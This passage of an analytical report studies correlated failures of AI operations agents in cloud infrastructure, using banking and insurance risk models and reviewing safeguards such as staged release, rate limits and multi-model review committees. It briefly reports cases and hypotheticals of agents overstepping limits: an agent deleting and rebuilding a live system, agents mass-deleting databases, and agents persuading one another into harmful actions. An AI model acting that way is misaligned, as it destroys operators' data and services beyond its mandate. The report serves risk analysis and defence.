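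Moving to another supplier requires spare capacity there. Anthropic buys expensive short-term computing when demand is high, which suggests that it has little to spare. But it could pause research and training to make room for customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in that period, so serving customers was about a quarter of that spending. In principle, Anthropic could lose its largest supplier and still have enough computing for every customer.

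Moving work to another supplier takes time, because each model has to be ready to run on that supplier's chips and engineers have to stop the training jobs there without causing new problems. Customers had nearly three hours of errors on 3 September, even if Anthropic did move work out of Memphis. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its suppliers, which compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". They would be most tempted to do so in a large outage, when everyone wants the same spare machines.

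The developer uses the same software to distribute work across all its suppliers. If that software sends requests to the wrong place, working servers at four companies are no use. OpenAI's routing error may have been this kind of fault, although the company has not explained what was misrouted. Using several suppliers therefore protects a developer well against the loss of one site, but not against a mistake in its own systems, which its agents may increasingly write and maintain.

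Developers can also stop their agents. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that a developer can shut off a model for every customer within hours. Doing so would stop agents from starting more harmful changes, if someone recognised the pattern in time, but it would not reverse earlier changes or stop scripts that were already running. It would also take the model away from companies whose agents were working properly, including some that might be using them to recover from the same outage.

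This circular dependency would prevent a developer from recovering only if the fault disabled its model, no other model or site could replace it, and engineers could not make the repair without it. None of the outages described so far is known to have met all three conditions. Having a second supplier makes the second condition less likely, and practicing manual recovery makes the third less likely. But a backup model from another developer could offer less protection if it shared the first model's flaw, because it might repeat the change that caused the outage.

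## Measuring the risk with methods from finance and insurance

Bank supervisors have long dealt with organisations that each look safe but can fail together. Suppose ten banks own the same kind of bond, and each could survive a 10% fall in its price. The price hardly moves if one bank has to sell its bonds, but if all ten have to sell in the same week, it may fall by 20% and ruin them all, even though each would have passed an examination of its own accounts. Supervisors therefore examine not only each bank but also the whole system, which they call macroprudential supervision.

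The same reasoning applies to operations agents. The shop and the bank may each test an agent and find its failure rate acceptable, but neither test shows how many other companies' agents would fail on the same day. Financial firms already worry about related dangers. The UK government's *The value of resilience* reports that 82% of the UK banks, insurers and asset managers in a 2026 Bank of England survey named cyber attacks among the five biggest risks to the financial system. It adds that reliance on cloud providers can increase the scale of disruption.

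### How a shared factor changes the worst day

A lender with a thousand loans needs to know how many could default at once. Oldrich Vasicek and Michael Gordy developed the standard tool, the single-factor model, and international rules for bank capital rely on it. The model gives each borrower a hidden score that depends partly on the economy, which affects everyone, and partly on the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold.

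For a fleet of agents, the shared part could be how difficult the day's conditions are for their common model, and the separate part could be the state of each company's own systems. The score is

√ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where F is the shared factor, ε is the agent's own luck, and both follow a standard bell curve. The number ρ is the correlation between any two agents' scores. If each agent fails with probability p on an average day, its chance of failing on a day when the shared factor equals F is

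Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × F) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

Suppose 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, so that ten fail on an average day. If they are independent, about 20 fail on the worst day in a thousand. Now let ρ be 0.3. On the worst day in a thousand, F is −3.09, and the formula gives

Φ( (−2.33 + 0.548 × 3.09) / 0.837 ) ≈ 0.225

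so about 225 agents fail together. No agent has become less reliable on average.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. It is the correlation between the hidden scores, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 between the failures themselves. An analyst who measured 0.05 from failure records and mistakenly used it as ρ would expect about 50 failures on the worst day instead of 225.

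The bell curve is also an assumption, and Chen found that it understates how often language models all fail together. The table compares the other two cases with one in which the agents fail independently on most days, but a rare event such as a bad update stops all 1,000 of them about once every six years. In all three cases, each agent fails on 1% of days, and the two correlated cases have the same correlation between any two agents' failures.

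| How the agents fail | Failures on the worst day in a thousand | Average failures over the worst 0.1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 20 | About 22 |
| With a shared bell-curve factor | About 225 | About 285 |
| With a rare event that stops all of them | About 20 | About 480 |

The rare event doesn't appear in the middle column because it happens less often than the worst day in a thousand, which comes about once in three years. A company that checked only the figure in that column would conclude that its agents were independent.

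### Three measures and the data they need

The right-hand column of the table is the expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst days. It includes events that a single cut-off misses. But calculating it from past losses requires many years of data, since a hundred years of daily records contain only about 36 days in the worst 0.1%. Companies have used AI agents in cloud operations for a few years at most, so any expected shortfall for these agents has to come from a model or an invented scenario.

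CoVaR, a measure by the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, estimates how large losses across the whole system could get when one institution is in distress. Suppose at least 2% of a country's businesses are offline on the worst 1% of ordinary days, and at least 20% are offline on the worst 1% of days when AWS's Northern Virginia region is down. The difference of 18 percentage points measures how strongly an outage in that region is associated with outages across the country.

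Economists estimate CoVaR for banks from daily share prices, but cloud regions have no such price. Status pages and complaint counts record outages, but finding the worst 1% of days with a regional failure would require data from at least a hundred regional-failure days. CoVaR also doesn't identify causes. A small shop hosted entirely in the Northern Virginia cloud region would score about as high as the region itself, because the shop is offline whenever the region is.

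Network clearing, which Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe formalised in 2001, follows losses from one institution to the next. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million but has only $60 million. B has $10 million of its own and owes bank C $80 million. A pays B $60 million, B then has $70 million and pays all of it to C, and C is $10 million short. In a larger network, each bank pays

the smaller of what it owes and what it has, including what others pay it

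and a computer finds the payments that satisfy this rule for every bank at once.

The method needs a list of who owes what to whom, and supervisors can require banks to report this information. For the cloud, it would need a list of which services depend on which others. Researchers have been able to identify only some of these dependencies from outside.

Even with a complete map, the clearing calculation would not fit outages. Clearing only divides up the original loss, so A's shortfall of $40 million equals the combined losses of B and C. An outage can multiply the original loss. When Cloudflare's storage system failed in June 2025, the business that companies lost had no fixed relation to the price of that storage. Clearing also allows a debtor to pay 60% of a debt, whereas a login service that has 60% of what it needs may fail for every user.

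### Nagaraj and Lee's theory of a fleet

The most thorough attempt to adapt these methods to AI agents is the 2026 monograph by Nagaraj and Lee, the two Federal Reserve System economists who compared accidental failures with deliberate attacks. They start with one agent. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share of the money it would lose, times the amount it has lent. They define an agent's expected harm in the same way:

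probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

If each step has a probability h of causing harm and the agent takes T steps before a person checks its work, the probability of at least one harmful step before the check is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm times the share that nobody reverses.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 20 steps between checks, and each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The probability of at least one harmful action is about 2%. A bad change costs $1,000 per server if no one reverses it, but engineers notice 80% of bad changes in time and can reverse 75% of those. This avoids 60% of the harm, so the severity is $400 per server. If the agent can reach 50 servers, the expected harm is about 0.02 × $400 × 50, or $400 for each run of 20 steps. Letting the agent take 40 steps between checks would nearly double the expected harm per run.

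Multiplying averages in this way underestimates the expected loss if the three factors rise together. In a simulation of customer-service agents, Nagaraj and Lee assumed that an attack makes harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach. The true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Only 3% of sessions included an attack, but these made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. A large cloud outage could have a similar effect without an attacker, because agents would face unfamiliar conditions while engineers were too busy to check their work.

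**The loss floor.** For a whole fleet, Nagaraj and Lee divide each agent's loss into a separate part, with average μ, and a shared shock of size M that strikes every agent with probability s. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

M × s / (1 − τ) + μ

where 1 − τ is the share of worst cases included, as long as the shock is no more common than those cases. In their example M is 1, s is 3%, μ is 0.15, and the calculation covers the worst 5% of cases. The shock is present in three-fifths of those cases, so the average loss there is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Without the shock it would fall to 0.15. Adding agents averages out the separate losses but leaves the 0.6 untouched, like the shared error in companies' requests for servers.

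Agents that react to each other can raise the floor. If each agent passes on 60% of the average loss it sees among its peers, every loss in the model becomes 2.5 times as large. Nagaraj and Lee also show that these reactions can create a floor when the agents share no model and suffer no common shock. They assume that agents pass on 10% of their peers' average loss in normal times and 60% in a crisis. With a crisis in 3% of cases, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. Buying models from different developers would not lower this floor. However, the assumption that operations agents follow each other more under stress is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

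**The contagion threshold.** A fault may also pass from one agent to another, for instance through shared passwords. Let each agent be connected to c others on average, and let a fault cross each connection with probability q. If c × q is below 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a fraction S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−cqS)

If each agent is connected to ten others and a fault crosses 8% of connections, it reaches about five agents on average, however large the fleet is. If it crosses 20%, it can reach 80% of the fleet. If the fleet were divided into four isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one group could reach at most 20% of the fleet, although an attacker could start one in each group.

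Agents that read each other's messages can also persuade one another to do something harmful. Under the monograph's assumptions, the values of c × q for technical faults and persuasion add together. If they are 0.8 for technical faults and 0.4 for persuasion, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, even though an inspection of the technical connections alone would have found them safe.

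The accidents involving customers' agents show no sign of such spread between companies. The separation between customers' accounts probably keeps technical contagion well below the threshold. The result is more relevant within one large organisation, such as a provider whose own agents share credentials and tools.

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Prevention here means making an action impossible for the agent, as AWS does when it stops its operations agent from deleting resources. In their example, the worst plausible attacker causes an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of sessions, and the company will accept an average loss of $2,500 over the worst 1% of sessions. That worst 1% includes all the irreversible losses, so its average loss is at least $29,700, and about $148,000 in the simulation. More review and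 better ways to undo mistakes can't reduce that average to $2,500.

This follows from assuming that review never stops the irreversible action. The paper acknowledges that review can partly replace prevention if it can block some of these actions. On the paper's figures, review would have to block about 98% of them to bring the $148,000 below $2,500. That would be difficult, though not impossible, for an engineer approving changes during an outage.

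The claim that only prevention works is also partly a matter of definition. In an example about hospitals, the monograph counts compulsory human sign-off as prevention because the agent can't complete the action alone. If prevention includes every control that works before the action, the claim is unsurprising. The result still rules out relying on a monitor that reads the agent's logs afterwards, which is how some companies supervise their agents.

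Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative, so the 0.75 and the $148,000 are not forecasts. They leave open how to estimate the real values. The most important number, the chance of a shared shock, is the hardest to estimate because a fleet's whole history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none. Analysts also can't tell from total losses whether the cause was a shared weakness, contagion, or agents reacting to each other. The same difficulty arose with the AI outages of 3 September.

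### What large outages have cost

Insurers have to price rare shared failures even without good records. They call this accumulation risk, because one event makes claims from many policies accumulate. An insurer can estimate next year's claims for house fires and thefts from past ones, but it needs a separate catastrophe model for losses that strike many customers together, as Moody's explains. For an outage, such a model typically starts with a scenario, identifies the customers that depend on the failed service, estimates their losses and then applies the terms of their policies.

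CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 is the best-studied real case. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that it caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, combined its monitoring of about 6,000 technology companies with its own model of financial losses. It estimated that the update disrupted about a quarter of the 500 companies. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports an average loss of $44 million per disrupted company, ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

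The $5.4 billion excludes losses at smaller companies, in other countries, and among customers and suppliers affected indirectly, so the full cost was higher. That is still only about 0.03% of the 500 companies' annual revenue. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses across the market at $400 million to $1.5 billion (CIO Dive reports both estimates). Parametrix also warned insurers not to rely on this one event when modelling cloud outages. Hospitals, for example, were hit hard by the update but are less exposed to failures at AWS, Microsoft or Google.

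Estimates for cloud outages are even less certain. Three days after the AWS outage of October 2025, CyberCube estimated that it had affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. It thought the lower end more likely, because the outage was short and AWS would probably compensate customers. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collected estimates from across the industry for Microsoft's outage of November 2026. CyberCube expected losses of less than $100 million, with $350 million as a cautious upper limit, according to *Global Microsoft outage losses will be less than £75m* (O’Hanlon, 2026).

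Insured losses are a poor measure of harm. Recamara (2026) points out in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million* that payment depends on a policy's waiting period, which is how long an outage must last before cover begins, and on whether the policy covers accidental failures. A thousand companies that each lose ten hours of work may receive nothing if their policies start paying after twelve hours.

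### Scenarios for a larger cloud failure

Insurers and their advisers have also estimated the cost of hypothetical outages. The figures in the table come from Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017), Guy Carpenter's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), Lloyd's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*, and Parametrix (2026).

| Scenario | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
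|---|---|---|
| Hidden malicious code in a cloud provider's software (Insurance Journal) | Average of $4.6 billion to $53 billion, depending on severity; possibly $121 billion | Economic losses |
| Long outage at a leading provider (Guy Carpenter) | $14.3 billion | Insured losses in the United States |
| Failure of a top provider (Lloyd’s) | $15 billion | The US economy |
| 24 hours without AWS's Dublin region (Parametrix) | £1 billion | Revenue of UK companies that use the region directly |
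| 24 hours without AWS's Northern Virginia region (Parametrix) | £650 million | The same |

The malicious-code scenario is the closest to a flaw shared by many agents. Hackers plant code that spreads to the provider's customers, does nothing for a year, and then crashes their systems. CrowdStrike's accidental defect similarly lay dormant.

The UK estimates come from a study by Parametrix and the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre, which mapped the cloud regions that British companies use. Such maps measure exposure better than market shares do. According to Computer Weekly's *UK's largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages*, only 11% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, but those companies earn 64% of the revenue. The study leaves out losses further down the supply chain, which Parametrix and the Centre expect to be substantial.

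An estimate of the cost of a one-day outage of a cloud region applies whatever the cause, including a mistake by an AI agent, but the probability of an outage is harder to estimate. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the Guy Carpenter study put the insured loss from a one-in-100-year cyber catastrophe in the United States at $14.6 billion, and from a one-in-200-year catastrophe at more than $16 billion. Commercial cloud computing is only about twenty years old, so these frequencies are based on modelling and judgement, and AI agents could make them out of date.

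An insurer can limit its own exposure by covering customers who depend on different providers. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, propose a way to measure how well a set of policies is spread, and note that the European insurance supervisor treats a cloud outage as a key scenario for stress tests. But insurers first need to know what they cover, and according to Trout and colleagues, most of their exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning it falls under existing policies that neither mention agents nor charge for them. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which leaves their customers with the risk.

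### When an outage becomes a catastrophe

All the outages in this history were costly, but most of the organisations they affected resumed work soon after the service returned. An outage becomes a catastrophe when whatever depended on the service cannot recover even after the service is restored. That could happen if the outage lasts too long, data are permanently lost, or people were relying on the service for something that could not wait.

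Security experts surveyed by the reinsurer Munich Re thought that losing its main cloud provider for a day would cost a company about 1% of its annual revenue, according to Insurance Business' *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*. They expected the loss to grow in proportion to the length of the outage. One per cent of annual revenue is more than three and a half days' sales. At that rate, a company with a 5% profit margin would lose a year's profit in five days.

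Once an outage has lasted a few weeks, losses probably no longer follow a proportional rule. Companies that run out of cash can't pay their suppliers or staff, and some will close before the service returns. Losses then spread through unpaid debts, as network clearing describes. No recent outage at a large provider has come close to causing this across a whole economy. Most ended within a day, and the longer disruption in the Gulf followed military strikes.

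Deletion can do lasting damage in minutes. Engineers can restart the shop's servers if an agent shuts them down, but if it deletes the order database and every backup, the shop can't tell who has paid for what. Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on the backups as much as on the agent. Google still had live copies of its wiped storage cluster, but PocketOS lost even its backups. Suppose a shared flaw made agents at a thousand companies delete their databases on the same day. If 95% of the companies had a backup that the agent couldn't reach, 50 would still lose their data permanently, and the other 950 would all be trying to restore theirs at once.

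The harm also depends on which services stop. During Microsoft's outage in November, hospitals, courts and sheriffs' offices were without email for more than 12 hours, according to *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* (Sellers, 2026). Staff can often telephone instead, but they have fewer alternatives if they lose patients' records or the ambulance dispatch system. An estimate of lost revenue would not count the people harmed.

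Payments are another service with few substitutes. Lloyd's (2023) modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of the losses at three levels of severity, the worst of which is $16 trillion (PropertyCasualty360, *Cyberattack on major payment system could cost $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says*, 2023). The $3.5 trillion isn't directly comparable with the $15 billion for a failed cloud provider, because it measures global output over several years, but much of the gap probably reflects how many other activities stop when payments fail.

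Fear after a failure could add to the damage. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which terrorism insurance collapsed and construction projects stalled. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but the final cost may depend heavily on what people do after the systems are running again.

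### Where the comparison with finance breaks

Banks protect themselves against unexpected losses with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb a loss before depositors suffer. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent. A bank can cover a $10 million loss with $10 million of capital, whichever loans went bad. An agent might expose customers' records, take a website offline and break a regulation in the same hour, and these harms have no common unit of measurement. The safeguards aren't interchangeable either. Spare servers can take over a failed server's work but can't restore deleted data, and an engineer's time can't replace a missing backup.

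Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single figure for required capital with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. For ordinary mistakes, a company might be able to choose between more review and faster rollback, but no amount of either would make up for letting the agent delete backups.

Insurance has a similar limit, since it pays money but does not restore service. The amounts are also small so far. In 2026 investors bought a $35 million bond that pays out to Parametrix's insurance programme after severe cloud outages, according to Insurance Business' *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks*. The bond was 75% larger than the previous issue, but it equals only about 0.25% of the $14.3 billion that Guy Carpenter estimated for one long outage. Insurers would have to pay most of the rest from their own funds and from reinsurance.

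Banks can also study decades of defaults by broadly similar borrowers, but companies replace their AI models every few months, so records of last year's failures may describe agents that nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should base prices partly on tests of current agents, much as they use security test results for cyber insurance. Testing one agent at a time would not be enough, because accumulation risk depends on how often different customers' agents fail together.

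Emergency help is also harder to supply in the cloud than in finance. Shared mistakes moved a price in the markets that Ross and colleagues simulated, but in the cloud they use up capacity. A central bank can create money and lend it to a struggling bank the same day. Nobody can build a data centre that quickly, so companies that lose a cloud region have to compete for whatever spare capacity exists elsewhere.

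## Ways to limit correlated failure

Safeguards against correlated failure have to be in place before an outage starts. Engineers have developed a good set of them over decades of ordinary outages, and most work the same way whether a person, a script or an AI agent makes the mistake. But each safeguard blocks only some of the ways a fault can reach many organisations.

| Measure | What it limits | What gets past it | Main cost |
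|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Updates that cause trouble quickly | Dormant defects, false signals | Slower security fixes |
| Isolated cells | Damage from one customer or one failed part | The same fault in every cell | More spare servers |
| Narrow permissions and rate limits | Deletions and other mass changes | Small changes by many separate agents | Slower emergency repairs |
| Spare capacity | Overload after a partial failure | A defect on every server | Idle machines |
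| Practice without agents | Long outages when agents are down | The original fault | Engineers' time |
| Different models or clouds | Flaws in one model or provider | Shared flaws, shared signals | Weaker models, more complexity |

### Releasing every kind of change in stages

In a staged release, a new version of a model might reach ten of a thousand companies on its first day, so an error that appears within hours harms only those ten. CrowdStrike's file crashed Windows machines as soon as they read it, so even a one-hour trial on a few machines would have revealed the problem.

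The data that triggered the crashes at CrowdStrike and Google had skipped staged rollout. In its report on the June 2025 outage, Google promised to release such data gradually. Cloudflare announced the same for configuration changes after its outage that November. Changes to any part of an AI agent, including its standing instructions, also need a staged rollout, because one edited sentence could change the agent's behaviour at every company that uses it.

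Releasing an update in stages doesn't help if nothing triggers the defect during the trial, as with Microsoft's faulty Windows fix. Developers can look for such defects by replaying past outages to the new version during the trial. If an update makes agents mishandle one regional outage in ten, 50 varied replays would miss the fault only about 0.5% of the time. Replays can't cover a kind of outage that has never happened, though, and agents handle unfamiliar faults worst.

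The main drawback of staged rollouts is delay. If a security fix waits two weeks, attackers have two more weeks to use the flaw. Shortening the stages for urgent fixes is safer than skipping them.

### Dividing a service into cells

A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles only some of its customers and shares as little as possible with the other copies. If a provider divides a thousand customers evenly among 20 cells, a request that crashes one cell affects 50 customers. A cell also restarts faster than one huge system. After the S3 outage of February 2017, when a restart took far longer than expected, AWS brought forward its plans to split the slowest part of S3 into smaller cells.

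Dividing a server pool into cells increases the total number of spare servers needed. In one large pool, unusually quiet customers partly offset unusually busy ones. If customers' demand varies independently, dividing the pool into n equal cells multiplies the spare capacity needed for that variation by √n, or about 4.5 for 20 cells.

Route 53, the AWS service that answers DNS queries, uses a refinement called shuffle sharding. Suppose a service has eight servers, and one customer sends a request that crashes every server it reaches. With four fixed cells of two servers, a quarter of the customers lose their service. If each customer is instead randomly assigned one of the 28 possible pairs of servers, only customers with the same pair as the one who sent the request lose both servers.

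This depends on the bad requests coming from very few customers, so cells protect customers well from one faulty agent but poorly from a fleet that shares the fault. Suppose agents at ten companies, each with its own random pair of servers, send the same bad request. The chance that a given server is in none of the ten pairs is (3/4)^10, or about 6%, and about 89% of the other customers lose both their servers.

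Cells can also fail to contain an ordinary fault, as Microsoft's barriers between gateway servers did in November 2026. The only way to find such a problem in advance is to shut down a cell on purpose and check that the others keep running.

### Limiting what an agent can destroy

Tighter permissions would have stopped Kiro from deleting and rebuilding a live system. They have few drawbacks when an agent's job is narrow, but they are harder to set for an agent that has to repair unexpected faults, because nobody knows beforehand which permissions it will need.

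A rate limit allows an action but restricts how often it can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and its agent may delete ten an hour. If engineers take two hours to notice a mistake, the company loses 20 servers, whereas without the limit it could lose them all. After the S3 outage, AWS changed the tool responsible to remove servers more slowly and prevented it from reducing their number below a safe minimum. Google added rate limits to its automation after the software erased the company's content-delivery machines.

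Rate limits can't protect a company's only database, since a single deletion can destroy it. The provider can instead delay the deletion and keep the data recoverable for a week or so. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost its private cloud at Google in May 2024. Someone had left a setting blank a year earlier, so the system expired after one year and Google's automation deleted it without warning UniSuper. The deletion did not reach UniSuper's backups, but its members still had limited service for more than a week. Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention is strongest for actions like this deletion.

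A limit on each company does little to reduce the combined effect of a thousand companies. Only the cloud provider sees them all. If customers in a region normally delete five databases in ten minutes and 200 deletion requests suddenly arrive, the provider could hold the requests until someone confirms that the customers intended them.

Random delays spread out sudden surges of ordinary requests. In the earlier example, a thousand companies each needed 60 new servers from a control plane that could start 100 a second. If each company's software waits for a random time of up to 15 minutes before requesting them, the control plane receives requests for about 67 servers a second, which it can handle. The average company waits an extra seven and a half minutes. Ordinary software should choose the delay, because copies of one language model may tend to produce the same "random" numbers.

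All these limits can get in the way of responding to an emergency. Engineers who need to restart most of a provider's gateway servers can't do it ten at a time. An override that needs a second person's approval is a reasonable compromise, as long as the agent can't use it alone.

### Spare capacity and practice

To survive the loss of one of three equal zones, the provider or its customers have to pay to keep a third of the machines idle on a normal day. Spare capacity can also run out, as it did in the healthy zones during Google's London outage.

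Companies need a similar reserve for their agents, since a backup model is useful only if its developer has enough capacity to serve the extra users. Companies also need engineers who can run the infrastructure without any model.

Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which its engineers took a data centre or a whole region offline. According to the company's account of its October 2021 outage, that experience helped them restore services without overloading them. But they had never practised losing the entire network between data centres, as happened in that outage. A drill for a company that relies on agents should also remove the agents, along with any monitoring and login systems that would fail with them.

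Practice costs less than it might seem. In the earlier example of engineers who fall out of practice, outages averaged 1.5 hours, with one hour for most and six for the tenth in which the agent was unavailable. Now suppose that engineers keep their old repair time of three hours by handling one in ten of the other outages by hand. The average becomes

0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) + 0.1 × 3 = 1.38 hours

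which is slightly better overall, and the outages that disable the agent last half as long. Whether one outage in ten is enough practice is a guess.

### Committees of models

A company could also have a second model check the first one's changes. In earlier experiments, voting among programs removed many of the faults that few of them shared, but changing provider made little difference by itself. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* is the most relevant test for cloud operations. He and Yu (2026) built a committee of AI agents that approves or rejects infrastructure changes.

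An agent that wants to make a change submits the exact operations, its evidence, and conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as "a working backup exists". A committee of two, four or seven other agents reviews the proposal, with more reviewers for riskier changes. The reviewers run on different models and have specialist roles such as security or backups. They can read the relevant data but can't change anything. A reviewer's vote counts for more if its past judgements have been reliable, and some specialists can veto a change. A separate program carries out the change only if the committee approves.

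He and Yu compared this committee with three simpler checks on 370 proposed changes, 120 of them harmful, and ran each proposal five times.

| Check | Harmful changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent checks its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Committee with one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Committee with several models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two mistakes in 600 trials. If an agent proposed 1,000 changes and 20 were harmful, a committee with these error rates would probably stop all 20 but also block about 30 safe ones. The median review took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk.

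The comparison between the two committees probably overstates the value of diversity. The single-model committee used a small, fast model, while the mixed committee could draw on two leading ones, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers. Specialist roles also mattered, as the mixed committee approved 14.8% of harmful changes when He and Yu gave the reviewers generic instructions instead. Nogueira and colleagues found otherwise for code, where varying the prompts did little to reduce the overlap between the programs' failures.

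When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors were perfectly correlated, the approval rate for harmful changes rose to 8.4%. The committee did much better at lower correlations, but the simulation used a Gaussian copula, which Chen found to underestimate how often models all fail together. The proposals came from templates that the researchers wrote, not from live systems. The researchers also assumed that a human reviewer would typically take 12 minutes but didn't test any, so the results can't establish whether the committee is safer than an engineer.

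Even a perfect committee of this kind would miss some joint failures because it examines one company's change at a time. Committees at a thousand companies could each approve a sensible move to the same healthy zone, and together those moves could overload it. If those companies all bought the same committee service, they would also share any flaw in it.

### Checks that fail differently

Safety standards have long treated organisational separation as a sign of independence. Ghanem gives the example of IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, which calls for reviewers who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions while using the same AI model. Ghanem argues that independence has to be measured for each pair of builder and checker, because a reviewer can be independent of one agent but share another's blind spots.

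A check that uses no language model may complement an agent better than a second model would. The fixed rules in He and Yu's experiment missed about a third of the harmful changes, but a rule against deleting the last backup works no matter how convincing the agent's explanation is. If the rules and the agent's check of its own work failed independently, using both would let through about 6% of harmful changes. Mathematical proofs can give stronger guarantees for the properties they cover. Neither rules nor proofs help if someone has written the wrong requirement, as happened with the generator controllers in London.

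People can also provide a different kind of check, but they lose some of their independence if they read the agent's diagnosis before forming their own. A company could show its engineers the symptoms before the agent's explanation. That would take longer, so it makes most sense for changes that are hard to reverse.

### A second cloud

Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once so that payments can continue if one fails, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Regulators and risk managers also want European clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of financial trades, to use a wider range of cloud vendors. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they see reliance on a few technology suppliers as an obstacle to resilience.

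The gain from using two clouds depends on what they still share. If each cloud works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, a company would be offline for about 30 seconds a year. But some software has to direct traffic between the clouds, and if it works 99.95% of the time, the company would be offline for about 4.4 hours a year. That is half the downtime of a single cloud, but hundreds of times more than 30 seconds.

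Running on two clouds means paying for duplicate servers, keeping data synchronised and training engineers on both systems. A company may have to give up features that only one provider offers. The backup cloud may also run out of capacity. If AWS failed completely and customers accounting for a fifth of its business moved to Microsoft, Microsoft's load would rise by about 27%, judging by the two companies' market shares.

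For a small shop, a tested backup of its data in another cloud is probably worth more than a complete second system. Restarting from a backup takes longer, but the shop wouldn't lose its orders for good.

### What the EU and UK regulate

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. Regulators use the registers to find suppliers that many firms share, and can oversee the critical ones directly. They published the first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. It has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg.

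*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the regulators' first annual report on incidents under DORA, which traced a third of technology failures to outside suppliers. The regulators' powers over these suppliers are weaker than the list suggests. They can inspect a provider and recommend changes. If it refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it, but this would be very hard to do with a cloud that much of the industry needs. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that the regulators may have limited control over the American providers, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

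A list can also leave out important suppliers. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, noted that companies not among the 19 had experienced disruptive incidents. Cloudflare was not on the list, and it had a worldwide outage in November 2025 on the day the regulators published it.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the country's financial system. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Treasury finding that two-thirds of UK firms rely on the same four cloud providers. Those four came under oversight on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine.

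These suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with severe disruption and rehearse their response to incidents. They must also keep regulators and customers informed during a major outage. But the rules cover only the critical services they sell to financial firms. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), banks remain responsible for their own suppliers and contingency plans.

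### Do the rules reach AI agents?

Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) notes that none of the nine UK suppliers is a specialist AI developer, although a committee of MPs asked the government to designate AI providers. Financial firms already depend heavily on bought-in AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

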